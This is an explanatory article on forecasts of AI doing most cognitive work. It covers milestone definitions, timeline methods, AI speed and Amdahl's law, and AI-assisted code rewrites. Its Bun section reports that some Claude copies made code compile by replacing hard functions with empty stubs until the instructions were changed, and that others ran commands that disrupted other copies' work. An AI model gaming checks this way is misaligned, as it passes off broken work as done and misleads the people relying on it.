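# Forecasts of AI doing most cognitive work, and which human skills would still matter

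## What it means for AI to do most cognitive work

Cognitive work is work that a person can do without using their body, such as writing, coding, analysis, planning and giving advice. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does a good deal of it. Many forecasters expect AI eventually to do most of the cognitive work that employers now pay people for, and to do it much faster. They disagree by decades about when this will happen. They also disagree about what human skill, labour and judgement would be worth afterwards, which is a separate question.

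The idea of machines doing most cognitive work predates the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* also includes his remarks that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", and that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation while people had more imagination. For a long time, the second remark was a sound guide to choosing a career.

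Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that over the past decade human-level AI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete goal for the next ten years at many of the largest AI organisations. In July 2026, as young PhDs queued to meet OpenAI's recruiters at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo that for most tasks he would choose its latest announced model, GPT-5.6, over a human research intern, whose work goes beyond routine calculation.

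### Ability, use and pay

"AI does most cognitive work" can mean that AI becomes able to do most cognitive tasks, that firms and households use it for most of them, or that buyers stop paying people for them. Forecasts often treat these as a single event, though years could pass between one and the next.

In a hypothetical but plausible forty-hour week, an accountant in a small practice spends fourteen hours entering and matching transactions, ten preparing tax returns and monthly reports, eight getting missing papers from clients and asking about odd payments, five giving advice, and three reviewing and signing. If a model in 2027 could match the transactions, prepare the returns and write most of the client queries as well as she can, AI would be able to do most of her week's work. Nothing in her office would change on the day of the model's release, because some clients keep their records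 on paper, the firm's insurer has not decided whether to cover the model's errors, and the partners want a person to check every return.

Suppose the practice takes until 2031 to clear those obstacles, and the model then does thirty of the accountant's forty hours of work. She still earns a salary because clients want someone to phone, tax returns need a signature, and cheaper accounts have brought in customers who used to go without. Her salary ends only when nobody will pay for her remaining hours, which might happen in 2036 or never. These events can also overlap or happen in a different order. For example, an employer who expects capable models next year may stop hiring trainees this year.

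Most published forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do the work, not when it will be used to do it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption." One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another gave dates for "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

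The combined forecast reached even odds in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people who answered about occupations had first worked through specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), which may have shifted their expectations. They may have pictured more physical work, or answered about adoption instead of ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, in a world where AI is better at every task, or may not have thought hard about the question. If the adoption explanation is even partly right, specialists confused what AI could do with how it would be used, even though the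 question told them not to.

### The definitions behind the dates

Five milestones carry most of the dates in this debate.

Holden Karnofsky (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not the AI resembles a human mind. Because this definition leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed one that AI could meet in several ways. AI might do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive it directly. Or AI might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide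 or more than half of all wages. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and described his uncertainty as very high. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing how large a change the word "transformative" was meant to convey.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed meaning beyond AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. One careful version comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost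 up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page has a different wording, about beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar for skill.)

The remaining two come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this into a thought experiment in which the system is placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate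 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, since there might be too few chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing capacity.

These definitions change, so each needs a date. In the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to its 2025 scenario, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also had to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. By that December, the group had dropped the requirement that it be thirty times as fast and thirty times as numerous, and required only that the AI match the best researchers' productivity. SAR forecasts from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore use different definitions, and their dates are not fully comparable.

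From least to most demanding, the milestones run roughly as follows.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Cost condition | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues, 2026) | Replace the best human researchers at an AI company | Whatever the company would accept | No |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky, 2016) | Cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, by any of several routes | Near human cost, on the jobs route only | Only on some routes |
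| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks | Up to five times human cost | No |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project, 2025) | Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A limit on computing capacity | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues, 2024) | Beat human workers at every task | Cheaper than people | Yes |

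The order is approximate because the milestones differ in more than one respect. SAR comes first because it concerns a single occupation, although it sets the highest standard within that occupation. Karnofsky placed transformative AI below AGI and high-level machine intelligence, reasoning that a system superb in a few important fields could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. TED-AI may require more skill than high-level machine intelligence, but the latter, the survey's milestone, covers physical work such as wiring a house as well as cognitive work such as writing a contract, and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people.

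Forecasters disagree about how long it would take to get from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Project treats this step as further AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait think it depends on outside constraints, such as collecting data in fields other than AI. If they are right, a lab could automate its own researchers years before it could automate accountants.

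Karnofsky's jobs test refers to the tasks of 2016, and the panel's definition of AGI refers to human performance in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard would change as people who work with AI get better at their jobs and take on new tasks. Under the panel's cost limit, a system that costs four times as much as the accountant still counts as AGI, but her firm would have no reason to buy it unless its speed were worth the extra cost. AGI in this sense could therefore exist for some time while hardly anyone lost wages because of it.

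80,000 Hours argues that the definition of AGI in a question on Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts, is both too strict and too loose. It requires general robotic ability, which many remote jobs don't need, but not the ability to complete long projects, which most of them do.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is best given as a probability for each year. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the rest of the century. This forecast's mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. Its median, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030, when the total rises from 45% to 53%.

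Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has already caused trouble. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a year-by-year story of AI overtaking its makers. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because these distributions have little room for earlier dates and much more for later ones. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave the full automation of coding at an AI company a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. He has since moved to much earlier dates, but a long tail of later dates is typical of such forecasts.

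Then there are the conditions attached. The panel's experts answered in two steps: how likely it is that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AGI exists and, supposing that happens, when. The median answers were 80% and 2050. "AGI by 2050" is therefore a conditional date. To remove the condition, multiply: half of 80% is a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional figure for 2065 was 75%, which comes to 60%, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

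Other forecasts, including that of Lifland and colleagues, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about this assumption. Some of its authors had not accounted for a slowdown, although its published notes implied that they had. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who accepts every technical judgement behind these forecasts but thinks a government-imposed pause has a fair chance of happening would expect later dates than the published ones.

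Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the chance of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year at which the chance would reach a given level. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents put even odds 34 years away when asked the first way and 17 years away when asked the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate, so they averaged the two. A five-year difference between two surveys may therefore be very weak evidence that their respondents believe different things.

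### What happens to the value of a skill

Knowing when AI will reach any of these milestones is not enough to tell which skills will gain value and which will lose it. Economists call AI a *substitute* for a skill when it makes the skill worth less, and a *complement* when it makes the skill worth more. The same system can be a substitute for some skills and a complement to others, even within one office.

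Suppose the accountant's practice has $10,000 a week to divide after its bills. Two bookkeepers get a total of $3,500, the accountant gets $2,500 and the owner keeps $4,000. The *labour share*, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is 60%. Now the practice replaces the bookkeepers with an AI system that costs $500 a week, so the system is a substitute for their skill. It is a complement to the accountant's skill, because she now gets tidy books every morning instead of waiting days for them, and can advise far more clients in a week. Her advice is now the scarce part of the service, and the owner raises her pay to $3,800 to keep her.

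Of the $9,500 left to divide, the owner now keeps $5,700. The accountant earns $3,800, about 50% more than before, but the labour share has dropped to 40%. If ten equally good accountants in town had been short of work, the owner could have kept her pay at $2,500, and the labour share would have fallen to about 26%. The national labour share covers every employer in the country, including the company that sells the AI system and pays engineers to build it, so we can't tell from one office whether the national share would rise or fall.

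## How much faster than people AI could work

The accountant gets her books every morning because the AI system works quickly and through the night. Each running copy of a model produces text and code faster than a person, a company can run thousands of copies at once, and no copy needs to rest. These advantages speed up a whole project much less than you would expect, given how large each one looks on its own.

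### One copy against one person

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. That is more than 110 times as fast as a typist, who types roughly 40 words a minute.

Leading models are a little slower than that. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 66 tokens a second on its highest effort setting and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69, or around 50 words a second (*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*). Models built for speed are much faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200 tokens a second.

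Typing is a poor measure of how fast people think, though. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a companion to the scenario, treats 500 words a second as fifty times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at about ten words a second. By that standard, today's leading models are about five times as fast as a person. Using thinking speed instead of typing speed therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of fifteen.

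A model that writes quickly can still take a long time to solve a problem. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra takes 265 seconds to start its answer because it reasons first, compared with 2.4 seconds at its lowest setting. In *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, the research group Epoch AI found that the delay also grew with the length of the input, even with reasoning switched off.

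Models also differ in how much they write to reach the same result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Fable tied on its main index, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. Although Fable writes slightly faster, its output takes about nineteen minutes per task at the measured speeds, compared with about seven for Astra.

Failed attempts also take time. On a test of reasoning over professional documents, Astra met every requirement in 31% of attempts. Failures cluster on the tasks that are too hard for the model, where a tenth try may go no better than the first, and someone has to work out which answer is right. Getting a fully correct answer can therefore take longer than the about three tries it would take if attempts succeeded independently and checking took no time.

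### How many copies could run at once

A rough estimate can start with the Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses as its unit of computing capacity. One H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 49 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token and writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. Each parameter needs about two operations, so each token takes about 98 billion operations.

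Now assume a data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, running at a tenth of their rated speed because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. The calculation then goes as follows:

- At full rated speed, one chip could produce about 20,000 tokens a second.
- At a tenth of that speed, it produces about 2,000, enough for 26 copies.
- The whole data centre runs about 2.6 million copies.

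The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The same data centre would run only about 78,000 copies if the model used ten times as many parameters per token and the chips reached only 3% of their rated speed. Keeping long documents in memory would reduce the number further. Anything from tens of thousands to a few million copies is plausible.

One running copy of an AI does not necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* counts human-equivalent workers only on tasks that AI can already do, and calls its estimate speculative. It also points out that companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population could double. The *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of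 its computing capacity, provided that algorithms first become much more efficient.

AI also gains a smaller advantage from not needing rest. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an AI copy that never stops works about 4.2 times as many hours.

### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

In spring 2026, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

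Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it might fail, and another applied the corrections. The copies then worked through about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, followed by Bun's test suite, which contains over a million automatic checks. Between 1 and 4 a.m. on 6 May, they saved 798 sets of changes.

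Some copies also ran commands that interfered with other copies' unsaved work. Others got code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the instructions. A single slow file search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and some tests crashed the machine.

The project used 690 million output tokens, or about 680 per line of code added. A line of code is perhaps ten or twenty tokens long, so nearly all the output went to reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts. If all 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged 11 tokens a second, about a sixth of Fable 5.1's writing speed. Much of the remaining time presumably went to reading, builds, tests and waiting for the next job.

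The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which makes the AI port roughly 33 times as fast in calendar time. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), and the team fixed all of them.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before coding agents. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that, by his accounting, the work took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and would once have taken a whole team a year or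 two. By those estimates, the rewrite was 3.6 to 7 times faster in calendar time.

GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and a team of AI agents with moving the Copilot runtime to Rust. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, since teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. Despite this review, no human read all of the new code.

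GitHub's rewrite was much slower than Bun's, even though its token bill was smaller. The method probably explains most of the difference in speed. Sumner translated everything on a separate branch and merged it once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time inside a product people were using. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review), and GitHub kept shipping new versions throughout.

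In one smaller project, a developer of the Ladybird browser, quoted by Willison (2026), ported its JavaScript engine by steering AI through hundreds of small prompts. In another, examined in The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, the software company Asana used OpenAI's Codex to remove an outdated testing system.

| Project | Size | Time with AI | AI cost | Owner's estimate without AI |
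|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | $165,000 | Three engineers for about a year |
| GitHub Copilot | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | A team for one to two years |
| Ladybird | 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Not given | One developer for several months |
| Asana | One testing system | Two weeks | $12,000 | At least five years and $6 million |

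The last column is the least reliable because nobody carried out the alternative. Asana's $6 million figure is based on four engineers at about $300,000 a year each for five years, which is a lot to spend on a chore the company had long put off. Sumner says Bun's team would never have spent a year on a rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one by one.

Rewrites also suit AI unusually well. Engineer's Codex argues that the old program serves as a specification for the new one, while a new product often has no clear test of success, but that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. The speedup looks less dramatic in ordinary maintenance. In May 2025, Microsoft engineers began trying a coding agent on .NET, a large and heavily scrutinised software platform. daily.dev's summary of their results, *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, reports that they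 accepted 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests and that the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it.

### More copies or faster copies

The copies could translate Bun's 1,448 files in parallel, rarely having to wait for each other. But the stages had to happen in order, because the copies needed the translation rules before they could translate, and the code had to compile before any test could run. A thousand copies would have shortened the translation stage, but they still could not have started testing before it was done.

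Faster copies help both with work that can be split up and with work that must be done in order. If a proof has twenty steps and each depends on the one before, doubling the speed of a single copy halves the time. Giving the proof to twenty copies may save no time unless they try different approaches to the same step and can quickly recognise the one that works.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses this distinction to explain a tenfold labour uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra compares it to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside. A team of ten researchers would get less done than one researcher in such a bubble, because they have to divide the work and keep one another informed.

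### The limit on total speed-up

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a project by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the faster part now takes p/s. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work in a project 50 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of its original time, so it goes about 8.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

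| Share sped up (p) | Ten times faster | Fifty times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

In the 90% case, the tenth of the work that AI doesn't speed up takes 85% of the new schedule. Making the AI another hundred times faster would raise the overall speedup only from 8.5 to just under 10. If the AI could instead do half of the remaining slow work, p would rise to 0.95 and the speedup to 14.5. The formula also works for extra copies. If 90% of a job can be split up perfectly, 64 copies finish it 8.8 times faster than one copy, and a million copies finish it just under ten times faster.

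Sumner merged the Bun port on 14 May, but on 8 July it was still available only as a trial version, after eleven rounds of security review. If a port by hand had needed the same eight weeks of trial, AI would have cut the whole project from about 420 days to 66, a speed-up of 6.4 times, compared with 33 times for the port alone.

### What stays slow

Outside software, much more of a project's time can go to steps that AI can't shorten. Cells in a laboratory dish divide at their own pace, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years. Builders commonly wait about four weeks for concrete to reach its rated strength. Planning authorities may have to leave proposals open for comment for a fixed period. Governments can also interrupt the supply of AI itself. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when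 the newsletter writer Gergely met Sumner.

Waiting for other people can limit the speedup from AI more than any other factor. Suppose an accounting practice takes twenty days to complete a tax return, working for two and waiting eighteen for the client to find receipts. Even an infinitely fast model would take eighteen days, which is only 1.1 times as fast. Organisations are also slow to adopt AI, which adds further delay.

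Amdahl's law may still be too pessimistic, because it treats the slow share as fixed. Better planning might make some experiments unnecessary or let a laboratory run them side by side. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to improving AI algorithms, and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. In that model, with computing power held constant, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour a hundred times as fast gives ten times the progress, close to the 9.2 that Amdahl's law gives when p is 0.9. At ten thousand times, Cotra's model gives a hundredfold gain, while Amdahl's law gives just under ten. The results differ because Cotra's model lets thinking partly replace the slow step. A better idea can sometimes make a computing experiment unnecessary, but it can't shorten a five-year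 follow-up of patients.

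## The case that AI will do most cognitive work within a few years

AI research is one of the few fields whose experiments run on computers. To test a new training method, a researcher writes code, runs it on a cluster of chips and studies the results, without the years of waiting that a clinical trial can require. Fast AI labour can therefore speed up more of this work than of almost any other kind, and the research produces better AI, which can speed it up further. Most people who expect AI to take over cognitive work within a few years are counting on this feedback loop.

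Their argument starts with coding. The AI Futures Project defines an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI then acquires *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and draw the right lessons from them, until the company no longer needs human researchers (SAR). After that, automated researchers build better automated researchers, and progress accelerates until AI outdoes top experts at virtually every cognitive task (TED-AI). Forecasters call this last stage an *intelligence explosion*, or *recursive self-improvement*. On this view, the resulting systems can do accountancy, along with other cognitive work, without anyone setting out to automate it.

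### What the heads of the labs expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought his AGI forecast forward twice in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three, which means late 2028 to late 2029. The report defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* gives Hassabis's definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is an easier standard to meet.

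Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, hold for "only a year or two longer". That points to mid-2027 to mid-2028, slightly later than Anthropic's earlier prediction of early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, tried to make the earlier prediction precise enough to test and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

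OpenAI's targets concern its own research. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) describes the plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in June. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a considerable part of the company's research alongside its staff, a much weaker milestone than SAR. On 29 September Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an earlier goal, an "AI research intern", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. According to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he said in a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", but he gave no date.

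None of these statements includes a calculation that outsiders could check, and lab leaders have a commercial reason to predict early dates because they raise money on the promise of AI. Two of the three now also ask for restrictions, which they have less commercial reason to do. Altman wants limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. Amodei called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

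### From brains to trends

Forecasts with published calculations are older than the current AI boom. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She had no such system to measure, so she based her estimates on "biological anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Several estimates for training a neural network comparable to the brain fell between them. She then projected when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would bring each amount within reach, and weighted the results. Her median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

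The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended heavily on how Cotra weighted them. Forecasters can now extrapolate from measurements of AI at work instead, as Cotra does in her own recent writing. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, and a month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering forecasts "already feel much too conservative". By November she argued that AI had dramatically accelerated AI research.

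The newer method has four steps: measure a trend, choose the level that counts as the milestone, extend the trend to that level, and adjust for automation speeding up the trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the exponential trend is in the uplift minus 1.

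Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder |
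|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Milestone at 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | March 2030 |

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time and hardly at all on the choice of milestone, but the evidence for the doubling time is thin. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing different groups and different averages. Taken at face value, the figures imply a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo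 lengthened it again to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

He treated 1.04 as close to a lower bound for the current uplift. That number comes from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these estimates were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

The group's full model, the AI Futures Model, adds the fourth step. Automated coding speeds up research, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute makes AI more capable, which lets it automate more coding.

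Until August, the forecasting model used a different measurement, the *time horizon*, to date its milestone. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The time horizon's growth rate may also be rising, and METR (2026) warned that the forecasting model's dates are highly sensitive to how quickly it rises, on which there is little data.

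The August version combined three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score for AI ability, and the team guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. I would not make much of this agreement, because the same few people chose all the inputs.

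The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

### How the team's dates have moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a scenario in which AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors' median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The model he used at the time gave December 2028, and he added more than a year in case it contained undiscovered mistakes.

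A commenter in the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* gives a statistical reason why a story of this kind predicts events too early. As the commenter understood it, the authors repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next and continued the story from there, which leaves out the chance of a long delay at each step. If each of three steps most likely takes six months but averages twelve, the most likely total can be about thirty months, while the story would allow eighteen. The individual details of a story are also improbable. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview from August, puts the probability of one central detail, the goals that the AIs adopt, at perhaps 10% or 20%.

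The team's later posts moved the dates back and then forward again.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

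A press account that quotes the team's view without giving the month can therefore be several years out.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that requirement brought the date forward because of a judgement about what the milestone demands, rather than a change in any trend.

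The team also checks its forecasts by comparing real progress with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

People who use the same model can still disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave it a 90% chance by 2050, and Lifland by 2070. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's output. Lifland allowed for unknown errors and a shortage of training data, and Halstead lowered the model's estimate of a 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%.

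### The November 2026 update

On 10 November the team published much earlier dates. The biggest reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

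They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it uses | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing research speed-up from each point of ability | July or December 2027 |
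| Tom Davidson's toy model | The feedback from better AI to faster research | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent, faster rate without accelerating further. It gives two dates, only one of which allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating labour uplift gives the latest date. Including the feedback from automation would bring that date forward, but the method relies on self-reports, which may overstate the uplift. The automation-level method also leaves out this feedback.

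The fourth method is based on a recent trend in which each extra ECI point has increased research speed by a larger factor than the one before. It gives December 2027 if the self-reported uplift figures are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole speed-up has happened since then, so the increase has been steeper and the method gives July.

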